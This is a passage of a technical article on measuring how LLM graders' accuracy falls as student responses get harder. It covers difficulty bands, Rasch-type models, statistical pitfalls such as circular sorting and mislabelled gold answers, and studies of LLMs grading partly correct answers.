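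Bell tested the two approaches on 350 boys in their final year of school in Western Australia, who had answered 40 reading-comprehension questions. After he removed 31 outliers, the slope of a boy's curve correlated at −0.84 with an index of how badly his answers fitted the Rasch model, so the two approaches were largely measuring the same thing. Slope correlated at only 0.38 with the number of correct answers, so it carried information that the total score left out.

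Bell concluded that the choice of model should depend on its purpose. The Rasch model has useful statistical properties for building a test that others will use again, but it has fewer parameters, so it describes a single set of results less fully. Cong and colleagues pursue both purposes to some extent, using a Rasch-type model to order the responses and the slopes to describe what that model leaves out.

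Slope also depends on how well the difficulty scale suits the system being tested. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) explains that a steep curve means the scale predicts a system's successes and failures well. A flat curve could therefore mean that a grader stays accurate on hard responses, or that different responses are hard for it than for the rest of the panel.

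Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, gave medical exam questions to 71 language models and found steep curves for models that were sensitive to difficulty and flat curves for those that were not. They argue that the two groups need different remedies. One possible cause of a flat curve is not following instructions. The models had to reply with a single letter, and the scoring counted anything else as a failure, so a model that often broke this rule could lose marks on easy and hard questions alike.

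A slope is therefore hard to interpret without the average. A grader with a gentle slope and a high average must do fairly well on hard responses, but one with a gentle slope and an average near 20% may do no better than chance at any difficulty.

### Whether a grader's slope carries over

If slope reflects a lasting trait of a model, graders with steep curves on one collection should also have steep curves on the other. Cong and colleagues compared the 17 slopes on SciEntsBank with the 17 on Beetle. The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the pairs of values follow a straight line, was 0.838. The Spearman correlation, which compares only their ranks, was 0.706. They concluded that sensitivity to difficulty is "a comparatively stable characteristic of LLM grading behavior".

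Grader ability is a useful comparison because people usually assume that a model's overall skill carries over from one test to another. The second row of this table shows the correlations calculated from the published abilities on the two collections.

| | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes (published) | 0.838 | 0.706 |
| Abilities (calculated) | 0.60 | 0.69 |

Slope appears much more consistent than ability across the two datasets by Pearson correlation, but the Spearman correlations for the two are almost identical. Much of the Pearson gap comes from Qwen3.5-0.8B, which did far better on Beetle than on SciEntsBank. Without that model, the Pearson correlation for ability rises from 0.60 to 0.73.

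With only 17 graders, both correlations are also imprecise. A standard calculation gives a 95% interval of 0.60 to 0.94 for the slopes and 0.17 to 0.84 for the abilities. These intervals overlap widely. They are also probably too narrow, because the calculation assumes the models are unrelated and most of them came from a few families. The results support the claim that slopes carry over between these two collections, but not that they carry over better than abilities do.

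Despite the correlation, individual graders can also perform very differently on the two collections. Gemma had the highest accuracy of the five graders on the hardest fifth of SciEntsBank, but its accuracy was among those that dropped sharply after band 3 on Beetle. OpenChat did comparatively well on hard responses in both collections.

None of this tests whether individual slopes differ by more than chance would produce. *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off* (2026) shows one way to test this. It compared single language models with systems that coordinate several model calls, fitting one statistical model in which every method had the same slope and another in which each had its own. The nine ratios between slopes ranged from 0.82 to 1.19, but every 95% interval included 1, so the study found no good evidence that any of the slopes differed.

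A model's slope could also carry over from one dataset to the other for reasons that have little to do with skill at grading hard responses. SciEntsBank and Beetle both consist of students' short science answers, and the graders chose from the same five labels for both. A model that overused one label on one dataset would probably overuse it on the other. If that label were correct more often in some difficulty bands than in others, overusing it would affect the model's slope on both. Testing the same models with other subjects, prompts and marking schemes would show whether their slopes hold on other grading tasks.

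## When a difference between curves is not real

One grader's accuracy can fall faster than another's on harder responses even if that grader is no worse at handling them. The difference can come from how researchers sorted the responses, the graders' overall accuracy, chance, or mistakes in the gold labels. These explanations are easier to rule out for some published differences than for others.

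### Sorting responses by the graders' own verdicts

Imagine 17 graders marking thousands of responses that are all equally hard. Each grader has a 40% chance of being right on any response, independently of the others, so its true degradation curve is flat. By luck, some responses still get ten or more correct verdicts and others get only three or four. If researchers sort the responses by the number of correct verdicts and split them into fifths, the binomial distribution gives these accuracies:

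| | Band 1 (easiest) | Band 2 | Band 3 | Band 4 | Band 5 (hardest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected accuracy (calculated) | 57% | 46% | 40% | 33% | 24% |

The slope is about −8 percentage points per band even though all responses are equally hard, because each grader's verdicts help determine which band a response goes into.

Only part of the decline that Cong and colleagues found is artificial in this way. When they split the panel in two, the halves' difficulty estimates correlated at 0.79, while two halves of the imaginary panel would show no correlation. The real declines are also larger. The imaginary graders' accuracy falls 20 points, from an average of 44% in the first four bands to 24% in the last. Llama-3.1-8B has a similar overall accuracy, but it falls 45 points on SciEntsBank.

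In the imaginary panel, the artificial decline is the same for every grader, so it wouldn't make one look less robust than another. It can differ between graders when some of them are related models. Suppose four of the 17 graders are copies of one model and always give the same verdict, while the other 13 remain independent. Every grader is still right 40% of the time, and every response is still equally hard.

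| | Easiest fifth (calculated) | Hardest fifth (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| The four identical graders | 96% | under 1% |
| The other 13 graders | 52% | 25% |

The four copies give the same verdict, so a response looks easy when they are right and hard when they are wrong. This makes their curve extremely steep, even though they are no worse at grading hard responses.

Real models from one developer aren't identical, so the effect should be much weaker in practice. But OpenChat-3.5, the only model in the panel without a relative from the same developer, was also the grader whose accuracy held up comparatively well on hard responses in both collections. Its lack of relatives might explain part of that result. It can't be the only factor, because Gemma-3-12B had two relatives in the panel and still did slightly better than OpenChat in the hardest band of SciEntsBank.

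#### Leaving out the grader under test

The usual remedy is to leave the grader being tested out of the difficulty estimate. Lin, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this in *FinExam-10K*, where 17 models answered 10,198 questions from preparation materials for two finance qualifications. For each model, they sorted the questions into easy, medium and hard using only the other 16 models' answers. In the imaginary panel of independent graders, this method would make every curve flat at 40%.

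Leaving out only one of the four copies would not be enough, because the other three would still help to sort the responses. The omitted copy's curve would run from 89% in the easiest fifth to 2% in the hardest. The panel should therefore exclude all models from the same developer as the grader being measured. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) tried this with 122 models from 17 developers on 1,000 multiple-choice questions. Leaving out one developer at a time barely changed the estimated difficulties, which correlated at 0.999 with the originals.

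Leaving out graders makes difficulty estimates less precise, especially when the panel is small. To compare Gemma with Qwen3.5-9B on the same difficulty bands, researchers would have to leave out three Google models and four Qwen models, so only ten graders would remain. The smallest possible standard error of a difficulty estimate, ignoring the penalty, would rise from 0.49 to 0.63. More responses would end up in the wrong band, which would flatten both curves.

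Researchers often check difficulty estimates by leaving out one model, but a high correlation with the full-panel estimates is weak evidence that they are stable. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) removed each of 12 models in turn and cited correlations of at least 0.91 as evidence of stability. But if 12 independent graders marked equally hard responses, the number of correct verdicts from 11 of them would correlate at about 0.96 with the number from all 12, because the two totals share 11 graders. The paper's difficulty model was more elaborate than a simple count, so 0.91 and 0.96 aren't strictly comparable. Comparing estimates from two halves of the panel that share no graders is a more demanding test.

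#### Using outside information

Difficulty can also be measured without the graders. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) used the share of human examinees who got each exam question wrong. It also tested how well disagreement among models predicted their accuracy on each question, and called disagreement a "structurally circular" measure. Disagreement explained 77% to 79% of the variation in accuracy, but only 47% to 60% when it came from runs with a different decoding method.

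For graded responses, the outside measure could be disagreement among teachers or a feature of the text. Cong and colleagues used a separate language model to estimate how strongly the reference answer implied each student's response. On SciEntsBank, responses that were less strongly implied tended to be harder, but the correlation was only −0.30. Bands based on this feature alone would avoid circularity but put many easy and hard responses in the same band.

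### Why weak graders can have flat curves

If a grader is nearly always wrong on easy responses, its accuracy can't fall much further on harder ones. The table shows four hypothetical graders that follow the Rasch model exactly, grading responses with difficulties from −2 to 2.

| Grader ability (θ) | b = −2 | b = −1 | b = 0 | b = 1 | b = 2 | Average | Slope (points per band) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
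| 4 | 100% | 99% | 98% | 95% | 88% | 96% | −3 |
| 0.8 | 94% | 86% | 69% | 45% | 23% | 63% | −18 |
| 0 | 88% | 73% | 50% | 27% | 12% | 50% | −20 |
| −2 | 50% | 27% | 12% | 5% | 2% | 19% | −12 |

The grader with an ability of −2 is worse than the one with 0.8 at every difficulty, but its slope is gentler. The best grader also has a gentle slope, because its accuracy is close to 100% at most difficulties. A ranking by slope alone would put the best grader first and the worst second.

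The 17 graders in the panel had overall accuracies between about 20% and 58%. Within most of that range, the Rasch model predicts steeper slopes for more accurate graders. Graders that did well on SciEntsBank also tended to do well on Beetle, so overall accuracy could explain part of the 0.838 correlation between their slopes on the two collections.

#### Comparing graders with equal averages

One remedy is to compare only graders with nearly the same overall accuracy, so that a gap in accuracy could not explain a difference between their slopes. On SciEntsBank, Phi-4-mini and Qwen3.5-2B both scored 45.5%, and OpenChat scored 44.6%. Graders would have to be matched separately for Beetle, where Phi-4-mini scored 41.6% and Qwen3.5-2B only 32.2%.

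#### Using log-odds

When the averages differ, researchers can plot the log-odds of being right, which are $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$ for an accuracy of $a$, instead of the percentage.

Under the Rasch model, log-odds fall by 1 for each unit of difficulty, whatever the grader's ability, so all four graders in the table above would have parallel straight lines.

The change of scale matters for the real graders. The next table compares each grader's average accuracy in the four easier bands of SciEntsBank with its accuracy in the hardest band. The last column shows how many times lower its odds of being right are in the hardest band. The averages and the odds comparisons are calculated from the published accuracies.

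| Grader | Drop in accuracy | Odds of being right shrink by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58 points | 39 |
| Phi-3-medium | 55 points | 25 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48 points | 9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45 points | 41 |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 36 points | 6 |

Llama's decline looks slightly gentler than Gemma's in percentage points but is far steeper in odds. Llama loses fewer points only because its accuracy starts at 47% and ends close to zero. OpenChat has the gentlest decline on both scales, so its contrast with Qwen doesn't depend on the scale.

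A difference between two slopes is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one variable (here difficulty) depends on another (here the grader). Statisticians have long known that the choice of scale can create or remove some interactions. *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* explains that this happens especially when scores have a floor or a ceiling. Domingue et al. (2022) warn that ordinary regression models can produce many false interactions when their assumptions don't suit the outcome. Fitting a straight line to percentages, which can't go below zero, carries that risk.

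Log-odds are better for testing whether a grader is unusually sensitive to difficulty, while percentage points are better when the number of mistakes matters, as it does to a teacher who has to correct them. Log-odds also become unstable as accuracy nears 0% or 100%, and are infinite at either end. A common fix is to add 0.5 to both the number of right verdicts and the number of wrong ones before taking the logarithm.

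### Graders with their own slopes

The Rasch model predicts the same curve for graders of equal ability, so any difference between their curves that the question terms don't explain is either due to chance or a sign that the model doesn't fit. To find out which, researchers need to know what curve the model predicts.

#### The person response function

Psychologists call the corresponding curve for a human test-taker a person response function or person response curve. It shows how the person's chance of answering correctly changes as questions get harder. *The Person Response Curve* (Trabin and Weiss, 1979) traces the idea to work by Charles Mosier in the early 1940s. David Weiss rediscovered it in 1973 while designing computerised tests that adapt to the person taking them. James Lumsden proposed it again a few years later, on the theory that a person's ability fluctuates from moment to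 moment during a test, and that more fluctuation would make the curve flatter.

Trabin and Weiss describe three imaginary people who each answer half the questions correctly but have different curves. One has a steep curve and gets almost none of the hardest questions right. Another misses some very easy questions, perhaps through carelessness, but gets some very hard ones right, perhaps by guessing.

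They then tested 151 psychology students on 216 vocabulary questions, sorted by difficulty into nine bands of 24. The difficulties came from earlier groups of students, which avoided circularity. For each student, they estimated a single ability, calculated the expected accuracy in every band, and compared it with the student's actual accuracy. The actual curve differed significantly from the expected one for 15 students, while about eight would be expected to differ by chance.

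To find the reliable deviations, the researchers divided the questions into two matched halves and repeated the test on each. Six students deviated significantly on both halves, when fewer than one would be expected to by chance, and four of the six also deviated on the full test. The shape of a student's curve therefore depended mostly on ability, with a few real exceptions. Language models may vary more than psychology students from one university, but showing that two graders' slopes really differ requires the same kind of evidence.

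The students' results also show that guessing can make accuracy level off. Each question had five options, and average accuracy was 33% in both of the two hardest bands, even though the last band was clearly harder. Trabin and Weiss used a model with a guessing parameter to allow for this. The accuracy of a grader that guesses among five labels when unsure could level off in the same way, and its log-odds would no longer follow a straight line.

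#### Estimating a slope for each grader

A more direct approach gives every grader its own slope, $a_i$:

$$P(\text{grader } i \text{ is right on response } j) = \sigma\big(a_i(\theta_i - b_j)\big)$$

The log-odds are $a_i(\theta_i - b_j)$, so they fall by $a_i$ for each unit of difficulty. If $a_i$ is 1 for every grader, this is the Rasch model. The table shows three imaginary graders, each with an ability of 0.

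| Slope parameter ($a_i$) | b = −2 | b = −1 | b = 0 | b = 1 | b = 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 62% | 50% | 38% | 27% | 50% |
| 1 | 88% | 73% | 50% | 27% | 12% | 50% |
| 2 | 98% | 88% | 50% | 12% | 2% | 50% |

All three have the same average, but their curves cross at a difficulty of 0. This model can therefore describe graders that the Rasch model can't.

The slope parameters only have meaning relative to one another. Doubling every $a_i$ and halving every ability and difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so researchers have to fix the scale, for example by setting the average slope to 1. Carroll (1990), in *Estimating Item and Ability Parameters in Homogeneous Tests*, simulated tests in which accuracy fell gently or steeply for everyone, then fitted the Rasch model, which has no slope parameter. The steeper the true curves, the more widely the estimated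 difficulties and abilities were spread. If a whole panel of graders became more sensitive to difficulty, the change would appear in the spread of the difficulties, not in any grader's slope.

Carroll also warned that one person's results can produce a very erratic curve unless similar questions are grouped. An LLM grader that has marked thousands of responses provides much more data than a person taking a 45-question test, so its slope is easier to estimate.

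To test whether separate slopes are needed, researchers can fit both this model and a common-slope one, as *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off* did, and see which better predicts held-out verdicts. They can also generate artificial verdicts from the common-slope model, then sort and plot them the same way as the real ones. Cong and colleagues already generated artificial tables of this kind to test their estimates. Curves plotted from those tables would show how much the slopes vary when graders differ only in ability and in their strengths on particular questions.

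*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) made a related check on nine language models, removing each in turn and measuring how far the estimated difficulties moved. The typical shift was 0.08 to 0.12 units, or 2.5 to 3.6 times what would be expected by chance under a one-parameter model like Rasch's. This is evidence that a one-parameter model can be too simple for language models, but it doesn't show that unequal slopes are the reason.

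#### When graders disagree about what is hard

A curve may also rise or have an odd bump because the responses don't have the same order of difficulty for every grader. *The Person Response Function as a Tool in Person-Fit Research* (Sijtsma and Meijer, 2001) shows that a person's curve never rises with difficulty if the questions have the same order of difficulty for everyone. The order is the same for everyone under the Rasch model, but it can differ between people when some questions separate strong and weak test-takers more sharply than others.

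Suppose response J has a difficulty of 0.5 and a discrimination of 2, while response K has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 0.5. A grader with Llama's estimated ability would have a 23% chance of grading J correctly and a 49% chance of grading K correctly. A grader with Gemma's would have a 65% chance on J and a 60% chance on K. J is harder than K for the first grader but easier for the second, so no single ranking of the responses by difficulty can fit both.

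A grader's curve can also be flatter because the grader is better at some questions than others. Researchers can check for this by sorting the responses to each question separately by difficulty, then comparing the graders on the easier and harder responses to the same question.

### How much of a difference could be chance

If a grader gets a share $a$ of the $n$ responses in a band right, the standard error of that share is

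$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

With 1,000 responses in a band, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points at an accuracy of 50% and 1.2 points at 16%. With 100 responses, it is 5 points at 50%. If all five bands have about the same standard error, the standard error of the slope is that value divided by $\sqrt{10}$, which is 0.5 points per band with 1,000 responses in each band and 1.6 with 100.

Accuracies near zero need particular care on the log-odds scale, because a small error in them changes the odds by a large factor. Lin and colleagues use Wilson intervals, which work better than the usual formula for small samples and for shares near zero. If the hardest band of SciEntsBank has 1,000 responses, Llama's 2.1% accuracy there has a 95% Wilson interval of 1.4% to 3.2%. The factor of 41 in the earlier table could then be anything from about 27 to 63, even if we treat Llama's accuracy in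 the easier bands as exact. Qwen's factor of 39 is within that range, so the data don't show that Llama's decline is steeper.

These formulas treat responses as independent, but a grader that misunderstands a question may misgrade many responses to it. Suppose a band has 1,000 responses, five to each of 200 questions, and a grader's verdicts on responses to the same question correlate at 0.2. The variance then grows by a factor of $1 + (5-1) \times 0.2 = 1.8$, so the standard error rises from 1.6 points to 2.1. Lin and colleagues had a similar problem with exam questions that shared a background text, and they warn against relying on very small p-values alone.

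A paired bootstrap takes account of this clustering and of the fact that both graders marked the same responses. It works as follows:

1. Draw questions at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original collection. Some will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. For each question drawn, include all its responses and both graders' verdicts on them.
3. Split the responses into difficulty bands, calculate both slopes, and record the difference between them.
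4. Repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the recorded differences is the confidence interval.

If the interval includes zero, the data don't clearly show that the slopes differ. Pairing usually narrows the interval because graders tend to succeed and fail on many of the same responses, so some of the random variation cancels out.

The bootstrap keeps the same panel of graders, so it doesn't measure the uncertainty that comes from the choice of panel. Researchers should therefore repeat the comparison with difficulties from different sets of graders. They should also allow for the number of comparisons. Seventeen graders make 136 pairs, and if all the true slopes were equal, about seven pairs would still differ significantly by chance at the usual 5% level.

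### Wrong labels in the hardest band

Good graders disagree with a wrong gold label, so a single labeling mistake can put an easy response in the hardest band.

If only 5% of the labels in a collection are wrong, but all the affected responses fall in the hardest fifth, a quarter of the labels in that fifth are wrong. Suppose that fifth has 1,000 responses, and a strong grader gets 225 of the 750 with correct labels right. On the 250 with wrong labels, it gives the true answer 225 times and matches the wrong label five times. Its measured accuracy is 23%, although its true accuracy is 45%. A grader that guesses at random among five labels scores 20% on both measures. The measured gap between the two graders is therefore 3 points, while the true gap is 25.

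Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found that wrong labels are a serious problem in tests of LLM graders. They collected answers from 114 models on about 21,000 items from seven benchmarks, including four that test whether models can pick the better of several responses. They then ranked the items by how many models disagreed with the gold label. Of the top 200, the items that looked hardest, 73.5% had wrong labels, excluding items with no clear answer.

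Land and Bikel look for wrong labels by checking which models disagree with each label. Stronger models should match a correct label more often than weaker models do, and a wrong label less often. The researchers fitted each item twice, once assuming that an arbitrarily strong model would always match the label and once assuming that it never would, and flagged the item if the second version fitted better. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, weighed several strong models' judgments and classified 95% of the 200 items with the strongest evidence of a wrong label as mislabeled. The researchers reviewed top-ranked cases by hand and found that GPT-5.4 sometimes judged a label correct when the item had no clear answer.

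The method flagged 5% of the items overall, but 32% of those in the hard chat section of the RM-Bench benchmark. Each item in that section pairs a short, correct response with a detailed one that contains deliberate errors, so models may prefer the flawed response for its detail. In an item from another benchmark, the response labelled as better gave business etiquette advice that falsely claimed women in Japan are expected to lead meetings.

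A grader's curve can also stay flat because the grader repeats mistakes in the labels, which keeps its score high in the hardest band. In the same audit, the reward model Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78% of the labels that the method flagged on these preference tests, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have seen the labels in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to these benchmarks. LLM graders could also have seen the labels in SciEntsBank, which has been public since 2013.

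A label can be correct even when most of the panel disagrees with it. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) flagged cybersecurity questions on which at least half the models chose the same answer and the gold label differed. GPT-5.4 then checked 998 of these questions against authoritative sources and found the gold label wrong for 238 and right for 653. Wrong labels are likely to be most common among the hardest items, but a rule that flags every majority disagreement will also flag many items with correct labels. Relabelling every flagged item would make the panel's majority opinion the gold label.

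Other defects are most common in the hardest band too. Lin and colleagues checked 30 questions from each of their three bands for missing tables or background text. They found one incomplete question in the easy band, five in the medium band and 17 in the hard band. A fuller check found that only 372 of the 1,437 hard questions were complete. The best model's accuracy on the hard band rose from 35% to 55% when the incomplete questions were removed.

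The remedy is to have experts recheck the labels, especially in the hardest band. Statistical flags can help them decide where to start, but the flags are less reliable with small panels of models. In Land and Bikel's tests, 98% of the top 100 flagged items had wrong labels when the panel had 114 models, compared with 85% when it had 15. The method also depends on strong models disagreeing with the label, so the panel needs to include some. Experts can make mistakes too. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) describes an expert who changed a right answer to a wrong one while correcting a well-known benchmark.

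### A procedure for comparing two graders

1. Estimate difficulty without either grader or any other model from their developers, and use the same bands for both.
2. Have at least two experts recheck a random sample from every band, without seeing the gold labels or the graders' verdicts. If the hardest band has many errors, check all of it. Correct the wrong labels, remove responses with no defensible single label, then estimate difficulty again.
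3. Compare the graders' overall accuracies. If they differ by more than a few points, find a closer pair or rely on log-odds to compare their sensitivity to difficulty.
4. Plot both curves in percentages and in log-odds, with the number of responses in each band and an interval around each point.
5. Use a paired bootstrap over whole questions to put a confidence interval on the difference in slope.
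6. Generate artificial verdicts from a model in which all graders have the same slope, and repeat the analysis on them. If differences as large as the real one appear often, the evidence for a real difference is weak.
7. Repeat the comparison on another collection with different questions, and preferably a different marking scheme.

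## Partly correct answers

Sorting responses by an expert's marks avoids the circularity of sorting them by the graders' own verdicts. The curve then runs from the worst answers to the best, and the hardest responses to grade could be anywhere along it. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues found that they were mostly in the middle.

### Ten yes-or-no decisions

High-school students answered two biology questions in Hebrew: how carbon monoxide from cigarette smoke impairs exercise, and why a man with anaemia finds exercise difficult. Both questions share a rubric of ten categories, each an idea that a full explanation should contain, such as a change in the rate or amount of energy production. The grader marks each idea as present or absent, so a response scores between 0 and 10.

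The test set came from 152 students who answered both questions. A biology education expert, who had helped to write the questions and the rubric, supplied the gold labels. A grader's error on a response is the number of categories it marked differently from the expert:

$$d = \sum_{k=1}^{10} |g_k - r_k|$$

Here $g_k$ is the expert's 1 or 0 for category $k$, and $r_k$ is the grader's. If a grader misses one idea and wrongly credits another, the total mark is right but the error is 2.

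The study compared five graders:

- a second biology education expert, who had used the rubric a few years earlier and went over it briefly with the first expert
- DictaBERT, a Hebrew model of the BERT type, which is much smaller than an LLM and which the researchers fine-tuned (trained further) on marked responses from 669 earlier students
- GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which received instructions and ten marked examples for each category

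Each LLM judged every category three times, and the majority verdict counted.

### Errors on the smoking question

The table shows the average error at each level of quality.

| Ideas present, according to the expert | Second expert | Fine-tuned model | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 1.32 |
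| 3 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.27 | 2.09 | 2.45 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 1.27 | 1.33 | 2.17 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 1.12 | 1.30 | 2.40 | 2.70 |
| 6 | 0.43 | 0.91 | 1.61 | 2.43 | 2.96 |
| 7 | 0.12 | 1.44 | 1.22 | 2.33 | 2.44 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 1.38 | 1.38 |
| 9 | 0 | 1.17 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Overall | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 1.40 | 1.66 |

GPT-5.2 made almost no errors on perfect answers but got an average of nearly three of the ten categories wrong on answers with six ideas. Its errors on the anaemia question followed a similar pattern. The fine-tuned model averaged fewer than 1.5 errors at every level, and the second expert averaged fewer than 0.7. GPT-5.2 was no better than the older GPT-4o.

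Some of these averages come from very few answers. The averages for answers with nine ideas are all multiples of a sixth, so there may have been only six such answers. The peak at any single level could be due to chance, but all four AI graders made more errors across the whole middle of the range than at either end.

A grader can both miss ideas and credit absent ones in a partly correct answer, but that alone doesn't explain GPT-5.2's results. GPT-5.2 made 1.10 errors per response when none of the ten ideas were present, all of them false credit, and 0.09 when all ten were present, all of them missed ideas. If its chance of misjudging each idea didn't depend on the rest of the response, its expected error at any level could not exceed the sum of these two figures, 1.19. It reached 2.96, so GPT-5.2 must have been more likely to misjudge the same ideas in half-right answers.

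Gurin Schleifer and colleagues suggest that very good and very bad answers give clearer signals, while middling ones need more interpretation. A student who half understands respiration may use the right words without connecting them properly. AlGhamdi (2026), in *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes matched keywords in university exam answers without checking whether the student understood the material.

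The researchers describe the second expert's agreement as stable across the range. This fits the results for the anaemia question, where the expert's average error was 0.31 for answers with three to seven ideas and 0.27 for the rest. On the smoking question the figures were 0.36 and 0.07, so the expert had more trouble with middling answers but still made far fewer errors than any AI grader.

### More examples in the prompt

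The researchers also tested GPT-4o with two, four, six and eight examples per category. Half of the examples in each prompt contained the idea. The next table shows the average of the published errors for answers with four to seven ideas, alongside the errors on perfect answers.

| Training or examples | Smoking, 4–7 ideas | Anaemia, 4–7 ideas | Smoking, perfect | Anaemia, perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
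| GPT-4o, 2 examples | 3.1 | 3.1 | 0.09 | 0 |
| GPT-4o, 4 examples | 2.4 | 2.9 | 0.18 | 0 |
| GPT-4o, 6 examples | 2.5 | 2.6 | 0.18 | 0 |
| GPT-4o, 8 examples | 2.8 | 2.6 | 0.18 | 0 |
| GPT-4o, 10 examples | 2.3 | 2.5 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned model, 669 students | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.27 | 1.18 |

Going from two examples to ten cut errors on middling answers by about a quarter on the smoking question and a fifth on the anaemia question. There was almost no room for improvement on perfect answers. The gains were uneven, and eight examples did worse than four on the smoking question, so the choice of examples may matter as well as the number.

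Gurin Schleifer and colleagues conclude that errors on partly correct answers shrink as a grader gets more data about the task. The GPT-4o results somewhat support this, but the comparison with the fine-tuned model is less clear because that model has a different design as well as far more data. Fine-tuning an LLM on the same 669 students' answers would help separate the effects of design and data.

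A badly chosen example can also make a grader less accurate on partly correct answers. Tang, Ambrose and Cheng (2026), in *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses*, had GPT-4o mark ten handwritten physics answers, each out of 20, with and without one example of an answer that had earned full marks. Four instructors gave one middling answer an average of 14.5. GPT-4o gave it an average of between 9.25 and 13 without the example, depending on the temperature setting, and between 3 and 6 with the example. The perfect answers still got full marks. Ten answers are too few to show how common this is, but a perfect example doesn't show a grader how much credit an incomplete answer deserves.

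### Claude's results on the anaemia question

Claude was the best of the three LLMs on the smoking question, with an average error of 0.91. On the anaemia question its average error was 3.86, by far the worst of any grader, although the two questions are similar and share a rubric.

Claude's errors also followed a different pattern, shrinking as the answers improved. When an anaemia answer contained none of the ten ideas, Claude credited an average of 5.57 of them, while tossing a coin for each idea would have credited five on average. Its error fell to about 4 for middling answers and 2.18 for perfect ones.

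Gurin Schleifer and colleagues caution that the prompts were originally written for GPT-4o, and that prompts tailored to each model might give different results. Using prompts written for another model could explain Claude's failure, but the study didn't establish the cause, and Claude had done well on the smoking question with prompts of the same design. A school that tested Claude only on that question would not have discovered the failure.

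### The drift towards "partially correct"

Gurin Schleifer and colleagues counted errors but did not examine whether graders were too generous or too harsh with partly correct answers. Cong and colleagues provide some evidence on this in their tables showing which labels the graders confused.

As responses got harder, the graders increasingly chose "partially correct incomplete" for responses that deserved one of the other four labels. But they often labeled hard responses that were partially correct as correct. Cong and colleagues suggest that graders default to the intermediate label when the evidence is weak or mixed, because it marks a response as relevant but not fully correct.

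A grader could make both mistakes on the salt and water question. It might mark the correct response "I put it on the evaporating dish" as partially correct because the response doesn't mention the salt, and mark the partially correct response about the cup left overnight as correct.

A grader can therefore use the intermediate label too often and still miss many of the responses that deserve it. Suppose 30 out of 100 responses are partially correct, and a grader uses the label 50 times but is right only 15 times. It has overused the label and still missed half of the partially correct responses. The two studies are compatible, and together they show that graders recognise clearly correct and clearly incorrect responses but are poor at judging where partial correctness begins and ends.

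*RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025) also found that a grader was too generous with incomplete work. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to give too many points to mathematical proofs that deserved 0 to 4 out of 7, and was more accurate on those that deserved at least 5.

Part of the drift that Cong and colleagues found could come from using the graders' own verdicts to sort responses into difficulty bands. Suppose most graders overuse "partially correct" equally on clear and unclear responses. Partially correct responses will then tend to look easy, because the label that graders overuse is the right one. Other responses will tend to look hard, and the hardest band will fill up with responses that graders wrongly called partially correct. Graders would seem to use the label more often when they are uncertain, even though uncertainty had no effect. Researchers could test this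 by counting how often graders use the label in bands based on an outside measure of difficulty.

Cong and colleagues suggest splitting the decision into smaller ones: whether the response is on topic, contains correct statements, contradicts the reference answer, or leaves anything out. This may help, but the biology rubric already split the grading of each response into ten yes-or-no decisions, and the LLMs still made most of their errors on middling answers.

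### Newer models on physics exams and essays

*Large-scale AI grading of handwritten physics assessments* (Pathak, Tiwary and colleagues, 2026) compared marks given by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the official marks on 7,058 parts of questions from two stages of India's Physics Olympiad and a university exam in quantum mechanics. GPT-5.5 graded everything twice, and the table shows its results from the second round, when it had more detailed instructions.

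| Official mark | GPT-5.5 also gave zero, partial or full credit | Exactly the same mark |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 80% | 80% |
| Partial credit | 86% | 33% |
| Full marks | 87% | 87% |

GPT-5.5 usually recognised that an answer was partly right but rarely gave it the same mark as the examiners. Exact agreement is harder to reach on these answers because several marks are possible between zero and full, so the size of the errors is a better comparison. When both GPT-5.5 and the examiners gave partial credit, their marks differed by 0.72 on average. GPT-5.5 gave partial credit to at most a fifth of the answers worth zero, and it gave those about one mark. Its average error across all answers worth zero was therefore only about 0.2 marks, assuming it rarely gave them full marks.

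Clearer marking rules helped on one question about Grover's algorithm, a method of searching with a quantum computer. The original rubric offered two points for a "detailed mathematical description" and left the grader to decide what an incomplete answer deserved. When the researchers replaced it with five specific requirements, exact agreement rose from 15% to 45%. They wrote the new rules after studying GPT-5.5's disagreements on the same students' answers, so the improvement might be smaller with new students.

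Errors on essays can follow the opposite pattern. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, collected 761 psychology assignments from three British universities and had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark them out of 100. The models' marks were off by an average of 3.8 points for work that human markers had given 60 to 64, but by more than 11 points for work given below 50 and for work given a first (70 or above).

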